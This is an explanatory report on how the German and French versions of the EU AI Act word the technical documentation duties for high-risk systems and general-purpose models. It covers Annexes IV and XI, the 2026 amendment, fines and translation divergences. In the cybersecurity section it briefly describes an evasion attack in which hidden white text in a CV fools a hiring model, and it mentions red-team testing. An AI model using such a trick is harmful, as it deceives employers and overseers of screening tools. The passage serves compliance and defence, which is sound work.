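# "Technische Dokumentation" and "documentation technique": the EU AI Act's technical documentation in German and French

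## The duty to document, and the legal standing of each language version

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies and authorities directly in every member state. It is available in all 24 official EU languages. Its short title is *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* in German and *règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* in French.

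Much of the Act follows the pattern of older EU product safety law. Before selling a product, a company shows that the product meets the legal requirements. It keeps the evidence ready for inspection in a file, the technical documentation. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) uses the German term "technische Dokumentation", and the same recital of the European Union's *Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), the Council's final text of May 2024, uses the French term "documentation technique".

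The Act requires two such files. Article 11 requires one for high-risk AI systems (Hochrisiko-KI-Systeme; systèmes d'IA à haut risque), which face the strictest requirements short of a ban, and Annex IV lists its contents. Article 53 requires the other for general-purpose AI models (KI-Modelle mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck; modèles d'IA à usage général), which can do many different tasks and go into many different systems, and Annex XI lists its contents. In both cases the duty falls on the provider (Anbieter; fournisseur), meaning whoever develops the system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. English, German and French each use one name for both files, so a contract that provides for "die technische Dokumentation" should specify the annex.

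Technical documentation has been compulsory for models since 2 August 2025. It is not yet compulsory for high-risk systems, because an amendment, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirement.

### The life of a high-risk file

The provider must draw up the file before the system reaches the market or enters service, and must keep it up to date. Under Article 11(1), the file must show that the system meets the requirements in the Act's core section on high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It must also give authorities and any notified body the information they need to check this. A notified body (notifizierte Stelle; organisme notifié) is an independent organisation appointed by a member state to test products against EU requirements.

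The conformity assessment (Konformitätsbewertung; évaluation de la conformité) is the first check, and it takes place before the sale. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment alone, through internal control under Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the file against the requirements, and verifies that the design process and its arrangements for monitoring the system after sale match the file.

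Biometric systems may need an outside assessment. A provider that has applied harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request) or the Commission's own common specifications may choose between Annex VI and Annex VII. Any other provider must use Annex VII, under which a notified body examines both the quality management system and the file. The body can ask for more evidence or tests, and runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the training, validation and testing data and, if all other checks prove insufficient, demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the file passes, the body issues a certificate, and the same body must assess any later change that could affect compliance.

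AI in products that have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices or lifts, follows the procedure in that law and needs only one combined file. Parts of Annex VII on examining the file still apply, and the amendment added an assessment of the quality management system.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system is placed on the market or put into service. Member states must make rules for keeping the file available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes down during that period.

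A missing file is itself a breach. Article 83(1)(g) lists it as formal non-compliance, alongside a missing CE marking, so an authority does not have to show that the system is dangerous or fails any test. The authority sets the provider a deadline to correct the breach. If the provider misses it, the authority can restrict or prohibit sales, or have the system recalled or withdrawn.

### Which language the file must be in

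Article 11 does not specify a drafting language. Companies in Lyon can write their files in English, and many will, since engineers often work in English. But if an authority makes a reasoned request for the documentation, Article 21(1) requires the provider to supply it in a language the authority easily understands. That language must also be an official language of the EU institutions, and one the member state has indicated.

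The Act does not list these indications. Each state makes its own, so a provider selling in Germany, Austria, France, Belgium and Luxembourg has to check five sets of national rules. German is a reasonable guess for Germany and Austria, and French for France. Belgium has three official languages, Dutch, French and German. Luxembourgish is not an official language of the EU institutions, so Luxembourg has to name a different one. Any of the five may also accept English, which would save a provider with an English file a good deal of translation.

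Under Article 77 as amended, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documentation from the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the provider if necessary. They are entitled to receive it in accessible language and a machine-readable format.

### What changed in 2026

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duty to keep a file now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, the duty was delayed because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies.

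Systems already on the market by the relevant date need a file only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in the summer of 2027 and not significantly redesigned since can therefore stay outside Article 11. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and the organisations that use the systems professionally (deployers; Betreiber; déployeurs) must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

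The Omnibus also lets small mid-caps give the Annex IV information in simplified form, as small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) already could. Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 employees and either no more than EUR 150 million in turnover or no more than EUR 129 million in assets. The Commission must produce a form for the simplified information, which companies choosing this route must use and notified bodies must accept. Article 11 sets the Commission no deadline. Until the form is out, it is safest for a small provider to assume that it owes the full Annex IV file, so the first thing to check is whether the Commission has issued the form.

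Two other changes reduce the number of companies that need an Article 11 file. Machinery has moved to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, and the Commission will write matching requirements into the machinery rules instead. For other regulated products, the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit duties under the Act, including those in Article 11, because the law covering the product protects people at least as well.

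A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The 2024 Act already obliged the original provider to help that company, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out such a conversion. The amendment also specifies that this help includes documents for assessing compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for instance for testing. In the French text of the amendment, as finalised by the Council of the EU, the original provider must supply "une documentation technique" sufficient to assess compliance. The German text has "technische Unterlagen", a looser term for technical papers. A French reader could take this to mean an Annex IV file more readily than a German reader would. The looser reading is more plausible, since the original provider may never have sold a high-risk system and so may never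 have had to write such a file.

### The fines

Under Article 99(4), a provider that breaches its duties, including those to draw up and keep the file, can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99(5), giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request from an authority or notified body can lead to a fine of up to EUR 7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps for both kinds of breach.

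A small mid-cap with a worldwide turnover of EUR 120 million that never drew up a file can now be fined at most three per cent of its turnover, or EUR 3.6 million. Before the amendment, the ceiling would have been EUR 15 million. For misleading answers to an authority, the ceiling falls from EUR 7.5 million to EUR 1.2 million. A group with a turnover of EUR 2 billion gets no such relief and faces fines of up to EUR 60 million for the missing file and EUR 20 million for misleading answers.

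National authorities will impose most of these fines. The Commission's AI Office is now the sole supervisor for some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can impose fines on the same scale and add daily penalty payments while a company refuses to answer a formal request for information.

### When the versions disagree

All 24 language versions of the Act are equally authentic in law, so the German and French texts have the same standing as the English, even though the negotiators worked largely in English. The leading case is *CILFIT* (283/81), which the Court of Justice decided in 1982. Italian wool importers were contesting a health inspection levy, and Italy's highest civil court asked when it had to refer a question of Community law to the Court of Justice. The Court answered in part that interpreting Community law involves comparing the language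 versions, and that courts must read each provision in its context and in light of the aims of Community law as a whole.

The Court returned to the point in 2021 in *Consorzio Italian Management* (C-561/19), holding that no single language version can be the sole basis for an interpretation or override the others. A national court of last instance does not have to examine every version, but it must take account of divergences it knows about, especially verified ones that the parties have pointed out. Either side in a dispute between a company and a German authority can therefore cite the French text.

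This is hard on a small company that reads only its own language. The Court gave some protection in *Skoma-Lux* (C-161/06, 2007), holding that a member state cannot enforce an EU regulation against individuals before the Union has published it in that state's official language. Once the text is published, faithfully following one's own version is not a complete defence, but it may reduce a fine, since Article 99(7) requires authorities to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent.

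One of two small divergences in Article 11(1) concerns what the file must show. In the amended English text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file must demonstrate "that" the system complies with the requirements. The French "que" means the same, but the German has "wie" ("how"), which on its wording alone requires more. The purpose of the file removes most of this difference, because an authority cannot assess compliance from a bare assertion. A provider who explains how the system complies satisfies all three versions.

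The other divergence sets English apart from both German and French. English requires the information "in a clear and comprehensive form", while German has "in klarer und verständlicher Form" and French "sous une forme claire et intelligible". "Verständlich" and "intelligible" both mean understandable, whereas a file of 4,000 disordered pages might be comprehensive without being understandable. The same paragraph already secures completeness by making the Annex IV items a minimum, so "comprehensive" can be read to mean "understandable" as well, though a prudent provider writes a file that is both complete and readable.

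The French and German versions also differ in the new rule on fines for small mid-caps. The French makes the lower amount a maximum ("au maximum"). In the German, the lower amount "gilt" (applies) to each fine, which, read alone, could make it a fixed fine. But the rule refers back to fines that Article 99 defines as upper limits, so the French reading is almost certainly right.

### Corrections to the German and French texts

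Some differences between language versions are mistakes, which the EU institutions correct by publishing a corrigendum (Berichtigung; rectificatif). Four rounds of corrections to the Act between September 2025 and April 2026 change nothing in the German or French text of Articles 11, 18, 21, 83 or 99, or of Annexes VI and VII. Only the first round, the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025) of 17 September, corrects the French version, removing a stray plural "s" in Article 10(2). The later rounds correct the Dutch and Slovenian versions (Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif*, 2025), the Czech version (Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif*, 2026), and the Spanish and Dutch versions (Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif*, 2026).

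The German corrections matter more, and two of them indirectly affect who needs technical documentation. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), published on 9 October, restores a missing "nicht" (not) in the definition of biometric categorisation systems. Without it, the definition covered systems that were merely a side function of another commercial service, which it was meant to exclude. Because biometric categorisation can make a system high-risk, someone who read the German text literally could have prepared documentation for a product that didn't need it.

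The other correction concerns the exemption for systems already on the market. The German text originally limited it to "Betreiber", the Act's word for deployers, while the French uses "opérateurs", a wider term that includes providers. Read literally, the German exempted a hospital that used an old system but not the company that built it. The corrected text uses "Akteure", the German equivalent of "opérateurs", and the 2026 amendment keeps that word.

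## What Annex IV requires for high-risk systems, in German and French

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine numbered points. The English wording below comes from the European Commission's *Annex IV* and the German from the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024). The French comes from the text the European Union (2024) published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

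In a hypothetical example, a software company sells employers a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for each vacancy. Annex III lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the company will need an Annex IV file.

### The nine points

Point 1 is a general description. The company states its name, the tool's purpose and version, and how that version relates to earlier ones. It explains how the tool exchanges data with an employer's personnel software, which software versions it needs, whether customers download it or use it online, and what hardware it runs on. It also includes the instructions for use and a basic description of the screens a recruiter sees. Photographs of a product's exterior, markings and internal layout are required only if the AI is a component of that product, so this company doesn't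 need to supply any.

Point 2 covers the parts of the system and how the provider built them, and will probably fill most of the file. Suppose the company took a language model from another firm and trained it further on 200,000 past applications. Point 2(a) requires a description of those steps, including any changes to the other firm's model. Point 2(b) requires the company to explain the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the assumptions, the expected output and any trade-offs. One assumption might be that employers interviewed the suitable candidates in the past. Point 2(c) covers the software architecture and computing resources. *General description of the AI system*, an online breakdown of Annex IV into items to fill in, has separate entries for the computing resources used in development, training, testing and validation.

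Under point 2(d), the company records where the 200,000 training applications came from, which jobs they cover, and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. Under 2(e) it assesses the measures that let people oversee the tool. Under 2(f) it describes any changes it has planned in advance, such as retraining every three months on new applications. Point 2(g) covers the testing procedures, data and metrics, possible discriminatory effects, and the test logs and reports. Point 2(h) covers cybersecurity.

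Point 3 covers how the tool behaves in use. If the tool ranks people with foreign qualifications less reliably, the company gives its accuracy for that group as well as the overall figure. The company also describes foreseeable unintended results and risks, including discrimination, as well as the oversight measures and the input the tool needs.

Point 4 requires the company to explain why its performance metrics suit this tool. Overall accuracy would be a poor metric, because if employers interview 5 of every 100 applicants, a useless program that rejects everyone would match their decisions 95% of the time. An authority would learn more from the share of interviewed candidates who appear in the tool's top ten.

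Point 5 is a detailed description of the risk management system under Article 9. Article 9(9) requires the company to consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18, which is relevant if employers use it to fill apprenticeships, because some applicants will be 16. Point 6 covers relevant changes the company makes to the tool over its life. Point 7 covers the harmonised standards the company applied, or its own solutions if it applied none. Point 8 is a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the company takes responsibility for compliance. Point 9 describes how the company will evaluate the tool's performance after sale and includes its monitoring plan.

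The table gives the terms that matter most for a comparison.

| Place in Annex IV | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | as applicable | soweit sie … von Belang sind | selon le système d'IA concerné |
| 2(b) | optimise for | optimieren | optimiser |
| 2(b) | classification choices | Einstufungsentscheidungen | choix de classification |
| 2(d) | in terms of datasheets | in Form von Datenblättern | en ce qui concerne les fiches |
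| 2(e) and 3 | human oversight | menschliche Aufsicht | contrôle humain |
| 2(g) | metrics | Parameter | indicateurs |
| 2(g) | test logs | Testprotokolle | journaux de test |
| 3 | control | Kontrolle | contrôle |
| 4 | performance metrics | Leistungskennzahlen | indicateurs de performance |

### What a provider may leave out

The opening words of Annex IV qualify all nine points. The English version requires the information "as applicable to the relevant AI system". The German "soweit sie … von Belang sind" means "so far as it is relevant", though "von Belang" can also suggest importance. The French "selon le système d'IA concerné" means "depending on the AI system concerned". Taken alone, the German might let a provider omit an item that applies but seems unimportant, while the French makes the contents vary by system without clearly permitting any omission.

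As with the wording of Article 11, the purpose of the file removes most of this difference, because what counts as important depends on what the authorities need, not on what the provider thinks. The French wording also can't sensibly require an account of training for a system that nobody trained. The company owes the same contents under all three versions. If it omits an item, it would do well to write "not applicable" and give a reason, because an authority can't tell whether a blank was deliberate.

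Some items have their own conditions, which the English text marks with "where applicable", "where relevant" or "as appropriate". French uses "le cas échéant" in all six places where these phrases appear, and German uses "gegebenenfalls" for each of the three phrases, in points 2(d), 2(f) and 3. Both expressions mean roughly "if the case arises". "As appropriate", which Annex IV applies only to the specifications on input data in point 3, leaves more to judgement, including how much to write.

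A provider working from the English text might keep those specifications short or decide that none are needed, while one working from the German or French would more naturally include whatever specifications exist. The hiring tool shows that the difference matters little. If the tool reads only typed PDF files in German or French, an employer who feeds it scanned letters will get bad rankings, and an authority needs to know about that limit whichever version it reads.

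### Datasheets and design goals

The versions diverge more clearly in point 2(d). The English "data requirements in terms of datasheets" is awkward, but it suggests that the provider should set out the information in datasheets. In machine learning, a datasheet is a structured record of where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. The German "in Form von Datenblättern" ("in the form of datasheets") is explicit. The French "en ce qui concerne les fiches" means "as regards the sheets". Read literally, it calls for the data requirements relating to some sheets, without requiring the provider to write any. "Fiche" is also a much broader word than "datasheet" and can mean an index card or a form.

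The German and French texts require the same information but differ on how to present it. Both cover the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the datasets, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and how it labelled and cleaned them. Under the French wording, a company in Lyon could defend ten pages of continuous prose, while a German authority could object that it had received no "Datenblatt" (datasheet). A datasheet satisfies every version, so a company that sells in both countries has no good reason to omit one.

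The English version of point 2(b) requires the provider to explain what the system is designed to "optimise for", which is its goal. The German "was das System optimieren soll" and the French "ce que le système est conçu pour optimiser" omit the "for", so both mean "what the system is to optimise". An employee documenting a hiring tool in German or French could reasonably answer "the order of the candidates" or "the hiring process", neither of which is the goal. The tool may be optimising for the likelihood that a recruiter invites the candidate to interview. This matters because a tool with that goal can learn to repeat recruiters' past prejudices.

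German and French engineers also speak of optimising a target function, so both texts can be read in the English sense, which an authority comparing the versions will probably adopt. The provider should name the quantity the system is designed to maximise or minimise. The German also adds the word "dabei", which ties the importance of the parameters to the optimisation, while the English and French versions refer to their relevance in general. An explanation of how much each parameter affects the ranking, and why the provider included it, would cover both meanings.

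"Main classification choices", in the same point, is easy to misread in German. The English most naturally means how the system sorts things, for instance job candidates into those to invite, keep in reserve or reject. The German is "Einstufungsentscheidungen", and the Act also uses the verb "einstufen" for deciding whether a system counts as high-risk. A German lawyer could easily fill this entry with an explanation of why the hiring tool falls under Annex III. The French "classification" has the same double meaning, since it appears in the heading of Article 6, on high-risk status. But it is also the normal French word for sorting by a machine-learning model, whereas a German engineer would more readily write "Klassifizierung". The technical reading is the better one in each language because everything around the phrase concerns design.

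### Metrics and test records

French uses "indicateurs" for "metrics" in Annex IV and in Articles 9, 13 and 15. German uses five words: "Parameter" in point 2(g) of Annex IV, "Leistungskennzahlen" in point 4, "Metriken" in Articles 9 and 13, and "Leistungsmetriken" and "Genauigkeitsmetriken" in Article 15.

"Parameter" is the most confusing of these terms because point 2(b) also uses it for the system's own parameters. An engineer filling in 2(g) could list the tool's cut-off score and the size of the test sample but leave out the tool's error rates. "Leistungskennzahlen" is less confusing, but German businesses use it for key performance indicators, so a manager might write under point 4 about how many days the tool saves per vacancy.

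The rest of point 2(g) rules out both mistakes, because it concerns the "Parameter" used to measure accuracy, robustness, compliance with other requirements and potentially discriminatory effects, and a cut-off score measures none of these. German providers must therefore provide the same information as French ones. But this divergence seems the most likely of those in Annex IV to leave a provider's technical documentation incomplete.

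The simplest remedy is to write "Metriken" throughout the German file and explain once that the word covers the "Parameter" of 2(g) and the "Leistungskennzahlen" of point 4. Article 15(3) also requires the accuracy metrics to appear in the instructions for use, which are part of the file. Without a common term, the same error rate could appear under three names in the same file.

The French text uses less consistent terms for testing than the German. Point 2(g) uses "données de validation et d'essai", but Article 10 calls the corresponding datasets "jeux de données […] de test". The German text uses "Test" in both places. Article 9 also uses "essais" for trials in real conditions, so a French reader might take "données d'essai" to mean data from a pilot with real applicants. The company should describe its ordinary test data under point 2(g) whether or not it has run a pilot.

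The English text of point 2(g) requires "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", which leaves unclear whether the logs must be signed too. The French is equally ambiguous, since "datés et signés" could describe both the "journaux" and the "rapports". In the German, the words for "dated and signed" stand between "alle" and "Testberichte", so they apply only to the reports. That reading also makes more sense, because a machine may generate thousands of log entries in an hour. A provider who signs a report that identifies the logs it is based on should comply under any version.

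### Oversight and control

Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The German text calls this "menschliche Aufsicht", which is close to the English "human oversight". The French text calls it "contrôle humain", but also uses "contrôle" in other senses. The word translates "control" in point 3 of Annex IV, forms part of "contrôle interne" (the provider's own conformity assessment) in Annex VI, and refers to enforcement by the Commission in the heading of Article 88.

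This matters because "contrôle" often means a check, and Article 14 requires more than checking. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A French company could wrongly suppose that it provides "contrôle humain" if a manager reviews a sample of rankings every month. For the hiring tool, the file should show how a recruiter can move a candidate up the list or ignore it altogether. "Aufsicht" is less misleading, though it can suggest someone who only watches.

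In French, point 3 uses "contrôle" in two senses, first in "le contrôle du système d'IA" and later in "mesures de contrôle humain". A reader who merges them may describe what recruiters can do and leave out the controls in the software, such as a block on rankings when an application is unreadable. German uses "Kontrolle" for the first and "Aufsicht" for the second. The French reference to Article 14 helps readers separate the two senses, and because point 3 lists only examples, a provider can't treat human oversight as the whole of "contrôle". The duty is the same in all three languages, but a French file is clearer with separate headings for technical controls and human oversight.

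### "Invasion de modèle"

The most obvious mistake in the French text is outside Annex IV, in Article 15(5), but it affects what a provider writes about cybersecurity under point 2(h). Article 15(5) lists attacks specific to AI, including inputs designed to make a model produce errors. The English name for one such attack is "model evasion", and the German text uses the English term in the plural, "model evasions". The French text has "invasion de modèle", but the correct word is "évasion". The error is in the Official Journal, and none of the French corrections published up to April 2026 fixed it.

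In an evasion attack, the attacker fools the model with misleading input and doesn't alter the model itself. For example, an applicant might claim every skill in a job advertisement by adding white text to a CV, which the software can read but a recruiter can't see. "Invasion" suggests someone breaking into the model. A French company that relied on that word could document its passwords and firewalls and never test for hidden text.

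The other term in the brackets, "exemples contradictoires" for "adversarial examples", helps only a little. Lawyers know "contradictoire" as the word for adversarial proceedings, but to most other readers it means "contradictory". However, the French text first describes the attack in ordinary words, as "entrées destinées à induire le modèle d'IA en erreur" (inputs meant to mislead the AI model). That description matches the German and the English, so the duty to deal with such attacks, where appropriate, is the same in all three languages. The French text of point 2(f) contains a smaller slip, "aux les exigences", which has one article too many but doesn't affect the meaning.

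### Flaws in every version

In *An analysis of the technical documentation requirements of the AI Act*, a critique written in French, Maxwell and Breidenstein (2025) found several inconsistencies and ambiguities in Article 11 and Annex IV that are unrelated to translation. Point 1(g) of the annex requires a basic description of the user interface, and point 1(h) requires it again alongside the instructions for use, but only "where applicable". The company can write the description once and refer to it under both points.

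The oversight measures also appear twice, but these two entries differ. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the measures needed, and point 3 requires detailed information about them. For the hiring tool, the company might explain under point 2(e) why recruiters need to see the reasons for a ranking, and list under point 3 which reasons the screen displays.

The word "parameters" in point 2(b) is unclear in English, French and German. In Annex VII it refers to the values inside a trained model. A language model can have billions of these, and nobody could usefully explain the relevance of each. The Act doesn't define the word, but in point 2(b) it makes better sense as the factors that influence the result, such as years of experience or knowledge of a language.

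Annex IV also leaves open how much detail a provider must give, which, according to Hub France IA's practice sheet *Documentation technique du système d'IA*, remains a matter of interpretation until harmonised standards clarify it. The "detailed description" in point 5 could take three pages or three hundred. Templates help with the structure, but each reflects its publisher's choices. The German template from the testing and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) also covers the company's own standard and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, so a provider concerned only with Article 11 has to pick out the parts it needs. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has also published a *Technical documentation guideline* (2025), but it does not bind authorities in Germany or France.

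Point 8 requires the file to contain a copy of the declaration of conformity, but the provider can sign that declaration only after checking the file. Where a notified body carries out the assessment, the provider must also submit the file to obtain a certificate, which the declaration has to cite. The workable order is to submit the file without the declaration, obtain the certificate, sign the declaration and then add the copy. The hiring company assesses its own tool and needs no certificate, but it too should add the declaration last.

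## What Annex XI requires for general-purpose models, in German and French

The hiring company in the example built its tool on another firm's language model, and that firm must write its own technical documentation. Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and to keep the documentation up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. The provider hands over the documentation only when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority requests it.

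Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider must also give information to companies that want to build on the model. It must be enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act themselves, and Annex XII lists the minimum. This duty does not override the protection of the provider's trade secrets. The duty to inform authorities has no such reservation, but authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

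These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market at that point have until 2 August 2027 to comply. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

### Open models and systemic risk

Some providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the Annex XI file or supply the Annex XII information. Article 53(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), a consolidated French text, sets the conditions. The licence must let people consult, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights (the values a model learns in training), and information on the model's architecture and use. If the hiring company chose an exempt model, it would have to write the Annex IV account of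 that model from whatever the provider had published.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a provider that openly releases the weights of such a model must still write the technical documentation. Article 51 presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate models below that figure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, and may argue that its model is an exception. Even an exempt provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

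A provider outside the EU must appoint an EU representative unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative checks that the Annex XI file exists and keeps a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market. Article 53 sets no retention period for providers in the EU, but ten years is a sensible choice for them too.

### What each annex contains

Section 1 of Annex XI applies to all models. Point 1 requires a short profile of the model that covers its tasks, the systems it can be built into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and distribution methods, the architecture, the number of parameters, the types of input and output, and the licence.

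Point 2 requires more detail. The provider must explain what others need to integrate the model, how it designed and trained the model, and why it made the main design choices. It must describe the type, origin and amount of data, how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. It must also state the computing power used, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The Commission may set methods for measuring computing power and energy use so that authorities can compare providers' documentation.

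Looking for bias can require sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin. The 2024 Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose. The 2026 amendment extends the permission to model providers, where strictly necessary and under safeguards, according to recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026).

Section 2 applies to models with systemic risk. It covers evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, model adaptations, and the system architecture, meaning how the software components work together.

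Annex XII is shorter. It leaves out computing power, energy use and the reasons for design choices, but adds practical details such as compatible software versions and the maximum size of inputs. The English subtitle of the European Commission's *Annex XII* nevertheless uses the term "technical documentation" for this information, and the German and French subtitles use the equivalent terms. The French text of Article 53(1)(b) has only "des informations et de la documentation". A customer whose contract promises "la documentation technique du modèle" could therefore claim the full Annex XI file when the provider meant the shorter document, so here too the contract should name the annex.

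The table shows the main differences in Annex XI. The German comes from the EU's Official Journal. The French opening words and "date de publication" come from the Council's final text of May 2024. The other French terms come from the consolidated text.

| Place in Annex XI | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | as appropriate to | soweit es … angemessen ist | en fonction de |
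| Section 1, 1(c) | date of release | Datum der Freigabe | date de publication |
| Section 1, 2(c) | curation methodologies | Aufbereitungsmethoden | méthodes d'organisation |
| Section 2, heading | Additional information | Zusätzliche … Informationen | Informations |
| Section 2, 1 | evaluation protocols | Prüfprotokolle | protocoles … d'évaluation |
| Section 2, 2 | adversarial testing | Angriffstests | essais contradictoires |
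| Section 2, 2 | alignment | Ausrichtung | alignement |

The problems with "optimise for" and "metrics" in Annex IV recur here.

### How much a small provider may leave out

In English, the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) opens by requiring the listed information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The German "soweit es … angemessen ist" means "so far as it is appropriate" and limits what a provider must include, while the French "en fonction de" means "depending on" and makes the level of detail vary with the model's size and risk. A small firm in Dresden could argue from the German that describing its model's energy use would be disproportionate, and omit it. A small firm in Lyon would more naturally write two lines where a large laboratory would write ten pages.

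The French reading is better. Article 53(1)(a) makes the Annex XI items a minimum and doesn't mention size. The annex also lets a provider that doesn't know its model's energy use work it out from the computing resources, which few would need to do if they could drop the item. The Dresden firm can keep its entries short but, as under Annex IV, should give a reason for any it leaves blank. It can't use size as a reason to tell its customers less, because Annex XII doesn't have those opening words.

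The provider of a model with systemic risk must complete both sections of Annex XI in every language version, though the French heading of Section 2 makes this less clear. The English heading, which the Dresden data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, begins "Additional information", and the German has "Zusätzliche". The French has only "Informations", so someone who read that heading alone might think that Section 2 replaces Section 1 for these models. However, the French heading of Section 1 covers "tous les fournisseurs" (all providers), and Article 55 adds its duties to those of Article 53.

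### "Essais contradictoires"

In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to explain how to make a poison. In French legal usage, however, "contradictoire" ordinarily means that both parties take part. The judge must let each side answer the other, and an "expertise contradictoire" is an expert examination that both sides can attend and contest. A French lawyer could therefore take "essais contradictoires" to mean tests that the provider runs with the AI Office or a customer present.

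The rest of the sentence rules that out, since it allows purely internal tests, which would make little sense if a second party had to attend. The French text also gives "méthode de l'équipe rouge" as an example, a literal translation of "red teaming", the usual English name for such tests. Under Article 55(1)(a), the tests are meant to identify and reduce systemic risks. A French file would be clearer with "red teaming" in brackets after the official term.

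The German "Angriffstests" (attack tests) is easier to understand, but it could lead a company to assign the task to its security team, which might describe its attempts to break into the company's servers. A report on the servers alone would not satisfy this item, because Article 55 deals with the protection of the model and its infrastructure separately.

### Alignment, and a sentence that doesn't parse

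The same item covers "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often for a narrower purpose. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend, and recital 110 of the English text refers to "alignment with human intent". The French text uses "alignement", which is also the researchers' term. The German text uses "Ausrichtung", an everyday word for direction or orientation, while German engineers often use the English word. A product manager could therefore misread this entry and describe the model's "Ausrichtung" towards law firms or the Austrian market. Writing "Ausrichtung (Alignment)" would prevent this mistake.

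The grammar is a bigger problem than the vocabulary. In the English text, the provider describes the measures it put in place "for the purpose of conducting" adversarial testing, and "model adaptations" follows after a comma. It is unclear whether the provider must describe the adaptations themselves or only the measures behind them, such as staff, tools and approval procedures.

The French text allows both readings. "Des adaptations" can depend on "description" (a description of the adaptations) or on "effectuer" (to carry out adaptations). The German text suggests the first reading, because the verb "durchzuführen" (to carry out) comes before "Modellanpassungen" and closes the clause about the measures. The provider would then have to describe the adaptations, although the German sentence lacks the article that would make this certain.

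Under the narrow reading, a laboratory could report that forty people worked on alignment under a named director. Under the wider reading, it would have to explain which behaviour it rewarded, what data it used and how the model changed. The wider reading is more plausible, since an authority can learn little about a model from a staff list. It also adds less work than it seems to, because Section 1 already requires every provider to describe its training methods. It is safest to describe both the adaptations and the measures.

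### Data, dates and protocols

The English term "curation" covers choosing, cleaning and maintaining data. The German "Aufbereitung" means processing or preparation and fits cleaning better than choosing. The French "organisation" suggests arranging, so a provider might describe how it sorts and stores its files. These differences do little harm in Annex XI, because all three versions give cleaning and filtering as examples and require the provider to explain how it selected the data.

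Annex XII has neither the examples nor the separate item on selection. If a company in Lyon asks its supplier what it removed from the training data, the supplier could respond by describing its folders, and the French wording alone would give the company a weak basis for complaint. The company would have a stronger basis in the English and German versions and in the duty to explain the model's limits.

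The word for "release" matters if a model comes out in stages. Suppose the Dresden firm's managers approve a model on 3 March, five business customers get access on 20 March, and the public gets it on 2 May. "Freigabe" often means formal clearance, which suggests 3 March, while "publication" suggests 2 May. "Release" could mean either of the later dates. The Act's milestone is "placing on the market", the first supply for distribution or use in the course of business, which here is 20 March. The documentation can avoid the ambiguity by listing all three dates in three labelled lines.

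Another German term that could mislead is "Prüfprotokolle", which translates "evaluation protocols" in Section 2. These protocols are procedures for testing a model, such as public benchmarks. But a "Prüfprotokoll" is usually the record of a test, and Annex IV uses "Testprotokolle" for "test logs". A provider could therefore conclude that it should rely on other people's published results. The sentence in Section 2 also mentions other evaluation methods, which shows that the item concerns procedures. The French "protocoles" suggests this too.

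### The Model Documentation Form

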